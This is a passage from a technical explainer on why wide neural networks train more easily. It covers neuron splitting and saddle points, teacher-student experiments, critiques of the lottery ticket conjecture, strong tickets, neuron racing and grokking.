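(8/3)(x₁ + εx₂)² − (4/3)(x₁ + 2εx₂)² = (4/3)x₁² − (8/3)ε²x₂²

The x₂² term has the wrong sign, so the error rises. No small change lowers the error from here. To escape, the negative output weight must rise past zero, but the loss is flat along that path, so gradient descent doesn't push the weight that way. The randomness in SGD might eventually move it past zero.

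### When does a minimum become a saddle?

The general rule follows the same pattern. If the network has one output and the copies move a small distance δ apart in the direction u, with the neuron's overall contribution otherwise held as steady as possible, the loss changes by about

½·γ(1 − γ)·δ²·G(u)

where G(u) is the average of r(x)·a·σ″(w·x)·(u·x)², and σ″ is the curvature of σ. The factor γ(1 − γ) is positive when γ is between 0 and 1, so that both copies keep the sign of the original output weight, and negative when γ is outside that range.

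| G(u) | Both copies keep the original sign | One copy has the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|
| Negative in every direction | Saddle | Can trap training |
| Positive in every direction | Can trap training | Saddle |
| Negative in some directions, positive in others | Saddle | Saddle |

Every row has a way out for at least some values of γ. *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2019) extends the analysis to networks with several outputs, which have more ways out because the outputs can also be divided between the copies.

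The new neuron's starting weights matter too. A neuron with an output weight of zero and input weights unlike those of any existing neuron also leaves the output unchanged, but it usually changes the slopes of the loss. In the worked example, adding 0·x₂² to the best single neuron lets training lower the error immediately by increasing the coefficient from zero. A relu neuron whose input is negative on every training example doesn't help in this way, because small changes to its weights don't affect the loss. Fukumizu and colleagues proved that a minimum always remains a minimum when such neurons are added.

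Splitting neurons doesn't turn ordinary saddles into traps. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) proved in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that if the loss curves downwards in some direction at a saddle of the small network, it also does so at every corresponding point of the larger one. Martinelli and colleagues write that later work extended the main results to networks of any depth. They also write that in realistic settings, the lines and surfaces of inherited points almost always have at least a few downward directions, which they call "escape dimensions".

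This matters even if nobody splits neurons deliberately, because a wide network that starts from random weights contains all the inherited points from the beginning. Most training runs never come close to any particular one, but points that would have trapped a smaller network are much less likely to stop training in the wide one.

### A student that escapes

Martinelli and colleagues demonstrate the mechanism with a teacher network that has two inputs and four hidden neurons with softplus activation, a smooth version of ReLU. They first trained a student with three neurons, which stopped at a local minimum with a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴. Plots of its input weights showed that it had not reproduced the teacher's neurons.

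They then went back to the same starting weights and replaced the student's third neuron with two copies, each with almost exactly half the original's output weight. At first, the larger student learned in nearly the same way as the smaller one, and its loss levelled off near the value at which the smaller one had stopped. During this plateau, a tiny difference between the copies grew until they moved apart. The loss then started to fall again, and all four neurons converged to the teacher's weights.

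The difference between the output weights was only 10⁻¹⁵. The experiment also worked with a difference of zero, probably because rounding errors made the copies differ.

The example clearly shows the escape, but the larger student has only as many neurons as the teacher. The smaller one had too few to compute the function, so the fourth neuron was needed for the final computation as well as for learning. A second experiment comes closer to testing surplus neurons. A student with four neurons got stuck on the same four-neuron teacher, and the researchers split one neuron to make five. The network escaped and reached a lower loss, but then got stuck in another local minimum. Martinelli and colleagues say it isn't possible to determine how many extra neurons would be enough to reach the lowest minimum.

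Small details can also change which minimum a network reaches after escaping a saddle. Splitting a neuron slows the learning of the copies' input weights, so the three-neuron student and its split version did not follow exactly the same path. When the researchers corrected for this, the split network approached the saddle differently and reached a different minimum.

### Counting minima and saddles

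Extra neurons also increase the number of solutions. If the minimal network has four hidden neurons and only one solution apart from the order of the neurons, those neurons can be arranged in 4! = 24 ways, and each arrangement is an isolated point in the loss landscape. Şimşek and colleagues proved that one extra neuron is enough to connect all of them. While the extra neuron's output weight is zero, its input weights can change without affecting the network's output, so it can become a copy of any other neuron. The output weight can then shift gradually from the original to the copy, after which the original's input weights can change in the same way. By repeating this, the network can reach any order of neurons while its loss stays at zero.

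The number of inherited critical points (points with zero slope) also grows with width. To compare the two, Şimşek and colleagues count subspaces, which are flat sets of weight settings such as points, lines and planes. A solution with three neurons can be spread over four by assigning each of the four to one of the three roles and leaving no role empty. This can be done in

3⁴ − 3·2⁴ + 3·1⁴ = 36 ways

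A global minimum, a setting with the lowest possible loss, can also include idle neurons, which contribute nothing. One of the four neurons can be idle while the other three take the three roles, which gives 4 × 3! = 24 more arrangements and a total of 60. At a point with a higher loss, adjusting an idle neuron can generally reduce the loss, so the count of inherited critical points includes only arrangements without idle neurons.

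Their formulas give the following numbers when the minimal network has four neurons, if we assume that each smaller network has just one critical point to pass on:

| Width of the student | Subspaces of global minima | Subspaces of inherited critical points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 51 |
| 5 | 360 | 181 |
| 6 | 3,720 | 603 |
| 8 | 287,784 | 6,051 |

The imbalance at the minimal width is much worse for larger networks. If the minimal width is 30, a student with 30 neurons has about 43,000 inherited subspaces for every global minimum. Martinelli and colleagues use the same formulas to calculate that, as the student gets wider, subspaces of global minima become more numerous than inherited ones at around 1.5 times the minimal width. By four times the minimal width, they dominate completely.

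Depth makes the imbalance more extreme in both directions. If every layer has the same width, the ratio for the whole network is the single-layer ratio raised to the power of the number of hidden layers. Deep networks are therefore worse off than shallow ones when each layer has only a few spare neurons, and better off when each layer has many.

In experiments, extra neurons generally made training more successful. Şimşek and colleagues trained students from 50 random starts to imitate a teacher with four neurons. Only some of the students with five neurons found a global minimum, but all of those with 45 did. When the teacher had three hidden layers of four neurons each, students that were only slightly wider usually failed. Martinelli and colleagues trained students to imitate a network that had learned to recognize handwritten digits with 30 hidden neurons. Slightly wider students fell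 into two groups, a small one with a very low loss and a larger one with a higher loss. As width increased, more students reached the very low loss, and the loss of the others gradually decreased.

However, the number of subspaces doesn't give the probability that training succeeds, because the formulas don't measure how large a region each minimum attracts. A single minimum that attracts a large share of random starts matters more than a thousand that attract almost none. The formulas also leave out critical points that don't come from smaller networks. Martinelli and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that nobody knows what fraction of the inherited saddles hinder gradient descent.

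### What do the theorems about very wide networks guarantee?

For extremely wide networks, there are proofs that training succeeds. The best-known theory is that of the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. In a very wide network with suitably scaled starting weights, each weight has to change only slightly for the output to change a lot. The network then behaves almost as if its output were a linear function of its weights:

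f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ stands for the starting weights and ∇f for the slopes of the output with respect to each weight. With a linear function, the squared error is shaped like a bowl and has no bad local minima. If the slopes for different training examples are sufficiently independent, gradient descent with small steps reaches zero training loss.

These proofs assume either infinite width or a width that grows as some power of the number of training examples. Today's large language models have far more training tokens than parameters, so they are far from meeting either condition. The theory also describes a network whose hidden neurons barely change during training, so the network can use only the features it started with. The theory can't explain how a network learns a useful new feature, such as the neighbour-counting filters for the Game of Life.

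The mean-field approach allows neurons to change more. It divides the sum over neurons by their number m, lets m go to infinity, and describes the network by how its neurons are distributed over possible weights. Two networks can then be mixed by mixing their distributions, and the loss of the mixture is never higher than the corresponding average of their losses. Under certain conditions, including that the starting neurons cover every direction, training can settle only at a global minimum.

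But even with a guarantee for infinitely many neurons, bad local minima could still exist at every finite width. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) points out that these results give little guidance on how wide a network needs to be or how that width depends on the task.

The scale of the starting weights determines which theory applies. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes networks with one hidden layer. Very large starting weights lead to tangent-kernel behaviour, and moderate ones lead to mean-field behaviour. Very small ones lead to a third regime, in which the loss falls in steps separated by plateaus. During each plateau, the network is close to a saddle while inactive neurons slowly turn towards directions that would reduce the remaining error. Eventually one neuron grows quickly,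 and the loss drops. Saddles can therefore slow training considerably, even if they never stop it permanently.

### How many extra neurons are enough?

Huang and colleagues studied networks of ordinary width in a setting simple enough for exact calculation. The teacher and student networks are both sums of ReLU neurons with all output weights fixed at 1. The inputs are normally distributed, and the teacher's neurons point at right angles to one another. The loss is averaged over all possible inputs, so a shortage of data has no effect.

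They found that the local minima fall into families according to how many of the student's neurons point the wrong way. A neuron that points away from its teacher neuron causes an error, and the other neurons adjust to compensate. Turning the misdirected neuron back slightly then no longer lowers the loss. All the minima in a family have the same loss, so failed runs end at a few distinct loss values.

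Huang and colleagues calculated how training would proceed from 10,000 random starts when the teacher had 17 neurons. Students with 17 neurons often got stuck in local minima. Some families of these minima remained with 18 neurons, but with 19, almost all of the final losses were close to zero. The extra neurons made minima with few misdirected neurons unstable, although some minima with more misdirected neurons can persist.

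Here, two extra neurons were enough for most runs. That is a width of 19, only 1.12 times the minimum, whereas the crossover in the number of subspaces would suggest a width of about 25. This teacher is probably a favourable case, because its neurons don't overlap and none of them subtracts from the output. The student can't subtract either, which rules out splits like the one with γ = 2 in the worked example.

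At the opposite extreme, Sandbrink and colleagues cite teachers that students rarely match even with twice as many neurons. In their own experiments, students succeeded less often when the teacher had more neurons and more often when the inputs had more dimensions. The width at which training becomes reliable is therefore not a fixed multiple of the minimal width.

Sandbrink and colleagues use two kinds of local minimum to explain the differences between teachers. A relu neuron with one input computes relu(wx + b), which bends at x = −b/w. If training pushes this bend beyond the range of the data, the neuron's output is either zero on every example or a straight line across all of them. If the student gets stuck this way, Sandbrink and colleagues call the result an out-of-bounds minimum. In an interior minimum, all the bends are still within the range of the data, but the neurons have settled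 into a bad arrangement.

The simplest case has one teacher neuron and one student neuron. With unlimited normally distributed data and an output weight that always takes its best value, there are no bad local minima. But if the student starts in a very different direction from the teacher, its bend may move far out before it returns. If the data cover only a limited range, the bend can leave that range and never come back.

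When the student and teacher each have two neurons and no biases, and data is unlimited, there are still no bad local minima if the teacher's output weights have the same sign. If the signs differ, both student neurons can converge to the same teacher neuron and leave the other unmatched.

Sandbrink and colleagues' hardest teachers have output weights of the same sign, although the preceding argument might suggest that such teachers would be easier. Their neurons are very similar, and students that learn from them more often fail because neurons go out of bounds. The easiest teachers, with very different neurons and mixed signs, cause more interior minima but fewer failures overall. Calculations that assume unlimited data miss the out-of-bounds minima completely.

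Extra neurons probably help with each problem in a different way. If two student neurons have converged to the same teacher neuron, a third can match the one they missed. If a relu neuron is zero on all the data, a wider student can still match the teacher with its other neurons. Splitting the zero neuron wouldn't help, because both copies would also be zero.

### Low training loss and correct answers on new inputs

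In Huang and colleagues' calculations, a student with zero loss computes the same function as the teacher, because the loss covers all possible inputs. With a limited set of examples, a student can have zero loss and still compute a different function. Suppose the target is 6·relu(x) and the only training example is x = 1, with correct output 6. The network 6·relu(x) + 5·relu(−x) fits this example exactly but gives 5 at x = −1, where the correct output is 0. The second neuron outputs 0 on the training example but makes the network wrong for every negative x.

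The theorems about very wide networks guarantee only a low training loss. Martinelli and colleagues likewise consider whether training succeeds, but not whether the solutions work well on new data. A run that ends with zero training loss can therefore still fail the from-scratch test if the test requires accuracy on new inputs.

Fukumizu and colleagues suggest a connection between the two questions. When they added inactive neurons to a network that already fitted its data perfectly, the loss was flat in more directions for relu networks than for smooth ones. One type of mathematical bound on the error on new data is smaller for flatter minima, so surplus relu neurons might do less harm than surplus smooth ones. But these bounds are only upper limits, and the actual errors could be in a different order.

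## Does a wide network succeed by trying many small networks at once?

Frankle and Carbin suggested that wide networks are easier to train because they contain a huge number of smaller networks, each with its own random starting weights. If training succeeds whenever at least one of these smaller networks has good starting weights, then widening the network makes success more likely by adding more of them.

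The idea that a wide network succeeds by trying many small networks at once is the lottery ticket conjecture, which Frankle and Carbin explicitly called untested. They conjectured that large networks learn because they contain winning tickets, and that SGD finds and trains one of them. Their lottery ticket hypothesis is only that winning tickets exist. Experiments with tickets can't confirm the conjecture, because they train each ticket after deleting the rest of the network.

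Martinelli and colleagues collected more than 30 passages from papers, blog posts and lecture slides that explain the success of large networks this way. Some present the conjecture as if evidence already supported it.

### What a literal lottery requires

The explanation depends on three properties of lotteries. One winning ticket is enough, whatever the player's other tickets do. Each ticket wins or loses independently of the others. The chance of winning therefore grows with the number of tickets at a calculable rate.

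To test the first property, Martinelli and colleagues trained 100 students with four relu neurons to imitate a four-neuron teacher. Seven reached a loss of essentially zero, so their starting weights were winning tickets. The researchers then added a fifth neuron to each of these seven starts, trying 30 different sets of random weights for it, and trained the larger networks. Only about 65 percent of these runs succeeded, whereas all of them would have if one good subnetwork were enough.

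The fifth neuron can ruin a good start because all the neurons learn from the same error. Suppose the correct output for some input is 6, and the ticket currently gives 2. If the ticket is alone, gradient descent raises its output. But if another neuron gives 5, the total is 7, which is too high, so gradient descent lowers the ticket's output instead. For a ticket to win inside a larger network, its own weights must reach the solution, and the other weights must end up having no effect on the result.

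The second experiment used Conv-6, one of Frankle and Carbin's image networks. Martinelli and colleagues took winning tickets and restored half of the deleted connections, choosing the restored weights to turn the ticket's first gradient as far as possible from the direction it would have had without them. They then trained the network normally. Accuracy fell at almost every level of sparsity, so even in a practical network, containing a winning ticket doesn't guarantee success.

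But the restored connections' weights had to be chosen deliberately to cause this. When those weights were ordinary random ones, the enlarged networks did at least as well as the tickets alone. The first property therefore isn't always true, but it may be close to true for some larger networks.

The prediction about numbers is more clearly wrong. If a fraction p of four-neuron networks fail, and a wider network contains N independent four-neuron subnetworks, the chance that they all fail is p to the power N. Counting every choice of four neurons as a subnetwork, N is 5 for a network of five neurons, 15 for six and 35 for seven. The first row of this table gives the formula's predictions if 90 percent of four-neuron networks fail. The other rows use two alternative definitions of a ticket that Martinelli and colleagues considered.

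| What counts as a ticket | Failures at width 4 | Width 5 | Width 6 | Width 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any four neurons | 90% | 59% | 21% | 3% |
| A single neuron | 90% | 72% | 53% | 37% |
| Four neurons that belong to no other ticket | 90% | 88% | 85% | 83% |

(The second row assumes that each neuron has the same independent chance of learning something useful, and that the network needs four such neurons. The third counts a network of width 5 as one and a quarter tickets.)

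Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,000 students at each of these widths. The failure rate fell much more slowly than the formula in the first row predicts, and lay between the predictions of the other two. The mismatch is worse if tickets are counted as sets of connections, as Frankle and Carbin define them. A five-neuron network with two inputs and one output would then contain 455 tickets of the right size, and the formula would predict practically no failures.

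Subnetworks aren't independent draws because they share neurons. In a five-neuron network, any two groups of four have three neurons in common, so if one group has a bad start, the other probably does too.

None of this contradicts the existence of winning tickets. Pruning finds a ticket in a run where the other weights ended up small enough to delete, but the conjecture does not include that condition.

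### When single neurons are the tickets

The lottery explanation works better if the tickets are single neurons. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues, 2024) studies a task where this is almost literally true. The inputs have many dimensions, but only two of them matter. In those two dimensions, the examples form four clusters, arranged like the ends of a plus sign. The left and right clusters belong to one class, and the top and bottom clusters to the other. A network needs at least four neurons, one pointing at each cluster.

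When the data has little noise, a neuron's starting weights determine which cluster it turns towards. If two of the four neurons turn towards the same cluster, no neuron turns towards at least one of the others, and training can't correct this. If each neuron were equally likely to turn towards any cluster, independently of the others, four neurons would cover all four clusters in 9 percent of runs, and ten neurons would cover them in 78 percent.

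The starting weights don't always determine the outcome, though. In one experiment with noisy data, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues placed three neurons correctly and varied the starting direction of the fourth. The fourth neuron found the missing cluster from a wider range of directions when training began with easier examples than when the same examples came in random order. With little noise, starting with easy examples slightly reduced coverage of the clusters, because it pushed the network more firmly into the nearest bad minimum. With enough extra neurons, the order of the examples no longer mattered.

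Sparse parity offers another kind of lucky neuron. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* first gives a limit on what gradient descent can achieve when its gradients contain some noise. To find the k relevant bits out of d with probability δ, training needs roughly

parameters × steps × examples > ½ × δ × (number of ways to choose k bits from d)

There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 bits from 50. According to the formula, using a larger network, training longer or accepting more failed runs might make up for a shortage of examples. But the formula gives only a minimum, and meeting it doesn't guarantee success.

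The paper then proves that width can replace data for one type of starting weights. Each neuron starts with a weight of 1 on s randomly chosen inputs and 0 on the rest, though training can change all the weights. If those s inputs include all k relevant bits, the neuron can identify those bits from about s^(k−1) examples instead of d^(k−1).

For example, suppose 4 bits out of 100 are relevant and each neuron starts with 25 inputs. Only about one neuron in 300 starts with all four relevant bits, but such a neuron needs about 16,000 examples instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. A network with 20 neurons probably has no such neuron, while a network with 3,000 almost certainly has one.

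The results of about 200,000 training runs, with widths from 10 to 100,000 neurons, matched this theory. Wider networks learned from smaller datasets, took fewer steps and succeeded from more random starts. Extra width never hurt, even though one might expect a larger network to memorize a small dataset instead of finding the rule. The same pattern appeared with ordinary random starting weights, but results were best when each neuron started with only two inputs. Greater width also almost always helped in preliminary tests on 16 real tabular datasets.

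### A case where extra width gives no speed-up

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) had earlier looked for parallel search in sparse parity and found none. Five of its six authors also wrote *Pareto Frontiers*, so the disagreement is largely within one group.

Barak and colleagues varied the network's width from one neuron to three million and trained 1,000 networks in each setting. Three bits were relevant, out of 30, 40 or 50, and each network received new random examples at every step. Training time levelled off as width increased, whereas a network that searched for the right bits in parallel should finish about ten times sooner with ten times as many neurons. The main benefit of extra width was that fewer runs took exceptionally long.

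The spread of training times is also evidence against random search. A random guess at the set of bits is as likely to be right on the first try as on any later one, so a few runs should finish almost immediately, but none did in a million runs.

Barak and colleagues found that gradient descent gradually builds up a weak signal. The average gradient is slightly different for relevant bits than for irrelevant ones, so the weights on relevant bits drift steadily while the others mostly wander. Over t steps, steady drift grows in proportion to t, but random wandering grows only in proportion to √t. If the drift in each step is a hundredth the size of the random movement, it takes about 10,000 steps to stand out. The loss hardly changes for most of this time, then drops suddenly.

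A parallel search is faster only if some attempts are much faster than the typical one. Here almost none were, so adding more attempts made little difference.

A relu network needs k neurons to represent the parity of k bits, and networks of exactly that width could learn these parities too. On tasks with up to 30 bits, up to 4 of them relevant, they succeeded in at least a fifth of runs at the best learning rate, as long as each step used at least 16 examples.

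The difference in data probably explains most of the conflict between the two papers. With a fixed dataset, more training steps don't add new examples. A neuron that needs more examples than the dataset contains may never identify the bits, so success can depend on having a neuron that needs unusually few. With fresh data, a slower neuron only needs more time. Starting each neuron with only a few inputs also makes some neurons much luckier than others.

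### Frequencies that compete inside a neuron

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 23 hours, 15 + 10 = 2. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 512 ReLU neurons to do modular addition and found that the starting values determine what each neuron learns.

Each neuron has an input weight for each of the 23 numbers. After training, the weight for the number j follows a wave:

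α·cos(2πkj/23 + φ)

where k is the frequency, α is the size of the wave and φ is its phase, or how far it is shifted. The neuron's output weights follow a wave with the same frequency.

At the start, each neuron's random weights are a mixture of all 11 possible frequencies. He and colleagues derived equations for how these grow, assuming small starting weights and neurons that square their input. A frequency has an advantage if its waves start large and the phase of the output wave is close to twice that of the input wave. Once the phases match, a wave grows at a speed proportional to the square of its size, so small differences quickly become large. If two frequencies have matching phases but one starts 10 percent larger, then by the time the larger one has grown a hundredfold, the other has grown only tenfold.

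The starting values therefore decide the winner, as in a lottery, but this competition always has a winner. A winning neuron also can't solve the task by itself. Each neuron adds to the score of the correct answer, but also to the scores of some wrong answers, depending on its phase. When the neurons' phases are spread evenly, most of these errors cancel out, but some remain even in the idealized network that He and colleagues analysed. For 3 + 5, that network gives the highest score to 8, but also raises the scores of 6 and 10 (twice 3 and twice 5) by half as much.

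Extra neurons help the network cover all the frequencies and spread out the phases. But He et al. note that training can succeed without a large width, so the competition isn't evidence that extra neurons are necessary.

The neurons also develop independently only early in training. While all the weights are small, the network gives nearly the same probability to every answer, so each neuron's gradient depends almost entirely on its own weights. As the outputs grow, the neurons start to affect one another's errors, as the fifth neuron did in Martinelli and colleagues' experiment. Pinson's 2026 account of neurons that race to learn features is similarly limited, because it assumes each neuron stays active on the same examples.

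### Subnetworks that work before training

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) proved a stronger claim about tickets in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They showed that a large enough random network contains subnetworks that closely approximate any given smaller network, without any training of the weights. Researchers call these subnetworks strong lottery tickets.

Suppose the smaller network has a weight of 0.37. We can delete random weights but not change them, so one approach is to look for a random weight already close to 0.37. If the weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1, only one in a hundred is within 0.01 of it. Ten times the precision requires about ten times as many weights.

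Pensia and colleagues (2020) found that adding several weights together requires a much smaller pool of random weights. If the pool contains 0.61 and −0.24, keeping those two and deleting the others gives 0.37. A pool of ten numbers has 1,023 possible selections, and on average about six of them add up to within 0.01 of 0.37. Each additional number doubles the number of selections, so the pool needs to grow only with the logarithm of the precision.

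In a network, the pool consists of parallel paths that run from one neuron to another through an extra layer. Each path contributes the product of its two weights, and the contributions add up. The random network therefore has to be twice as deep as the one it imitates. According to *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (Tsayag and Lindenbaum, 2026), it also has to be wider by a factor proportional to log(nl), where n is the smaller network's width and l is its depth. Even for ten layers of 1,000 neurons, this logarithm is only about 9.

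Finding a strong ticket is harder than proving that one exists. The best-known method, edge-popup, freezes the random weights and gives each one a score. It keeps the weights with the highest scores and uses gradient descent to adjust the scores until the remaining network performs well. In a Wide ResNet-50 with random weights, this method found a subnetwork as accurate on ImageNet as a trained ResNet-34, which is smaller than the full Wide ResNet-50.

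Edge-popup requires the user to choose in advance how many weights each layer will keep. *Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by adding one dummy score for every real score in a layer and keeping the top half of the combined list. The more dummy scores there are in the top half, the fewer real weights the layer keeps, so the search determines the number.

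On small pictures of clothing, with 90 percent of the weights removed, the new method's untrained subnetworks were 78.0 percent accurate and edge-popup's were 77.7 percent accurate. This difference is well within the variation between runs, so the new method's main advantage is that it needs less tuning.

Tsayag and Lindenbaum report a larger improvement. They replaced the scores with gates that can be partly open during the search, and added random noise so that deleted weights could return. On CIFAR-10, a random Wide ResNet-50 reached 88 percent accuracy with 9.5 percent of its weights left, whereas edge-popup had reached the same accuracy with half of the weights left.

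### Why strong tickets don't explain training

A strong ticket has untrained weights but a trained mask, since all these methods use labelled examples to train a score or gate for every weight. When Christopherson and colleagues instead deleted 90 percent of the weights at random, the network was 9 percent accurate, no better than guessing among ten kinds of clothing. The information about the task is in the mask, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiments with untrained weights. Choosing which of ten numbers to keep, for instance, is equivalent to storing a ten-bit number.

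Ordinary training changes weights instead of deleting them, so a good mask could exist without affecting training. The theorems also apply to functions that gradient descent can't learn. A fairly small network can compute the parity of a particular 50 bits out of 100, so a somewhat larger random network almost certainly contains a subnetwork that computes it too. But there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 bits from 100, and the limit in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* implies that reliably finding the right ones with noisy gradients would take an impossible amount of computation or data.

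John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made a different objection in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021). He was responding to a popular version of the idea, in which a random network already contains a subnetwork that does the task fairly well, and training strengthens it while suppressing everything else. Wentworth doubted that networks contain circuits for recognizing dogs before training, because he thought even modern networks were too small for such circuits to arise by chance.

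Strong tickets contradict Wentworth's objection if any subnetwork counts as a circuit. ImageNet includes more than a hundred dog breeds, so the subnetwork in the random Wide ResNet-50 must be able to recognize dogs. But someone had to search through an astronomical number of possible masks to find it. In the complete random network, the other weights drown out its output, and nothing causes training to strengthen it in particular. The objection therefore still holds against the idea that useful circuits are already operating in the untrained network.

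Wentworth proposed that the tickets are instead the functions a network can reach through small changes to its starting weights, as in the theory of the neural tangent kernel. Training would then select one that fits the data. The network wouldn't need to start with a ready-made dog detector, but this proposal, like the kernel theory, has trouble explaining features that develop during training. For example, Barak and colleagues trained small networks that learned sparse parity, and proved that a model with so few fixed features can't represent every sparse parity well. These networks must therefore have learned new features.

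## What happens to the extra parameters during training?

Some of the parameters that researchers delete after training never became important. Others were useful for a while, until another part of the network took over their role. Neither case is evidence that learning needed those parameters. Showing that requires the from-scratch test or some other intervention during training.

### How a few neurons grow and the rest stay small

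In *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, Pinson (2026) follows individual neurons in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons that sort inputs into two classes. The starting weights are very small, so at first the network gives both classes nearly the same probability for every input. Pinson separates a neuron's direction, which determines the inputs it responds to, from its size, which determines how strongly it affects the output.

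Each neuron first turns towards a target direction, which is roughly the sum of the inputs from one class that activate the neuron, minus the sum of those from the other class. Two neurons that start in similar directions are active on nearly the same inputs, so they have nearly the same target. They become even more alike as they turn towards it. Pinson calls this mutual alignment.

A neuron that points far from its target changes direction quickly but hardly grows. Getting closer "unlocks" its growth. If a is the neuron's size and δ is its remaining angle from the target, then before the loss falls

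da/dt = λ·g·cos(δ)·a

where λ is the learning rate and g is the strength of the training signal, which is the same for all neurons with that target. Suppose one neuron is 20 degrees from the target and another is 60 degrees away. If these angles hardly change, the second neuron will have grown only about twelvefold by the time the first has grown a hundredfold.

As the first neuron grows, it reduces the error, which weakens g for both neurons. The slower neuron loses the signal it needed to catch up and stays small. Pinson calls this stage racing.

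### Merging and deleting

Alignment produces neurons that can be merged like exact copies, even if their sizes differ. For example, 2·relu(2x) + 1·relu(x) = 5·relu(x). Racing produces neurons so small that deleting them hardly changes the output.

Pinson tested this on a network with 250 neurons and very small starting weights, which learned to tell airplanes and cats from cars and birds in 200 small photographs. Merging the neurons that pointed in almost exactly the same direction left 150 and raised the loss by only 0.1 percent. Merging harmed the network when the starting weights were a more usual size, and also when it was trained on 2,000 photographs. But even in these networks, the neurons that were well aligned early in training tended to end up the largest.

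The theory also suggests why magnitude pruning early in training works badly. Groups of neurons have different targets, and some groups start growing later than others, so pruning too soon could remove a whole group the network needs. Targets can also shift once the loss starts to fall, which lets some small neurons catch up.

Pinson didn't remove any neurons before training, so the experiments don't show whether training needed the small ones. A losing neuron might have won from a different random start, so extra width could still help by supplying more single-neuron tickets.

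### A wide network that ends up narrow

In *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) prove that a wide network can become equivalent to a narrower one without starting from very small weights. They study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, trained by SGD with added noise and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

At the end of training, the neurons' input weights and biases point in at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways to divide the training inputs into two groups with a straight cut, including the case where all of them are on one side. For example, three inputs on a line can be cut after the first, after the second or not at all, so P is 3 and there are at most five directions. Merging the neurons that share a direction gives a network with at most five neurons, however wide the original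 was. None of the directions is redundant, because no two produce the same pattern of active and inactive neurons on the training inputs.

The proof assumes infinite width, unlimited training time, noise that shrinks to zero, and weight decay that stays above zero. It uses smooth, bounded approximations of ReLU and assumes that the distribution of the trained weights converges as these approximations improve and the noise vanishes. The limit on the number of directions can also be too large to restrict any real network. For 1,000 inputs of ten numbers each, it can exceed 10²³.

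The collapse can go much further than the theorem requires. Liang and colleagues trained 1,000 neurons on nine examples with two inputs each, for which the theorem allows up to 73 directions. Some neurons ended up near zero, and the rest gathered around a few directions, with less than a twentieth of a degree between neurons in the same group. Most of the neurons could be deleted or merged. However, the result doesn't show that a narrow network would have failed to learn the same function.

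### Memorization and clean-up

Weight decay can also remove a working solution. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, using 30 percent of the possible sums for training. It soon got every training example right, but took about 10,000 passes through the data to do well on the other sums.

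They worked out how the finished network adds. To score a possible answer c to a + b, it combines waves of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five different frequencies k. Every wave peaks at the correct answer, and at wrong answers the waves largely cancel.

This let Nanda and colleagues measure the network in two ways at earlier stages of training. They kept only the five frequencies in its outputs to see how well the general solution works by itself. They also removed only those five and measured the loss on the training examples to see how well the network can do by memorization.

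| Phase | Passes through the data | Loss on new sums | Loss with only the five frequencies | Training loss without the five frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The general solution therefore forms well before the network's answers improve. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorized solution acts as noise that corrupts the general solution's answers until the clean-up.

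Both solutions fit the training examples, but the general one needs smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. The sum of the squared weights falls while the circuit forms, and more sharply during the clean-up. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) measured the overall size of the weights in many training runs. When networks began to generalize, this size was typically 42 percent of what it had been when they finished memorizing.

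The clean-up is incomplete. Removing everything but the five frequencies from the finished network's outputs lowered its already near-zero loss by another 70 percent. The weights that represent the input numbers also contain a sixth frequency that later parts of the network hardly use. It may be left over from an earlier stage, but its presence doesn't show that it ever helped.

### Was memorization necessary?

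Nanda and colleagues showed by intervention that their networks need weight decay or some other form of regularization to grok. They did not test whether the general solution would still form if memorization were prevented, so their main experiment shows only that memorization came first.

Other evidence suggests that a separate memorization phase is unnecessary. With enough training examples, the loss on new sums fell together with the training loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites work in which researchers eliminated grokking by controlling the size of the starting weights.

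The delay can occur even in a network that cannot memorize. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a linear network that learned one of two patterns in noisy data, got stuck, and later learned the other. Its error on new examples stayed high during the delay and then dropped abruptly. This may be a different phenomenon from grokking in modular addition, since the paper suggests that the word "grokking" covers several mechanisms.

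### Competing subnetworks in sparse parity

In modular addition, the memorized and general solutions are mixed together in the same weights. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found a cleaner separation in sparse parity. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples of 40 bits, only three of which affected the label. To find the neurons that determined a network's predictions, they removed those with the smallest input weights for as long as the predictions stayed the same.

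Before the networks grokked, control was spread over a large share of the neurons. Afterwards, six neurons had control in three runs and eight in the other two. These neurons were no larger on average than the rest until shortly before the change, when they grew rapidly and most of the others shrank towards zero.

Even these small subnetworks are larger than they need to be. If each relevant bit is 1 or −1 and X is the sum of the three, the parity is

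1 + 2·relu(X − 1) − relu(X + 1) − relu(−X − 1)

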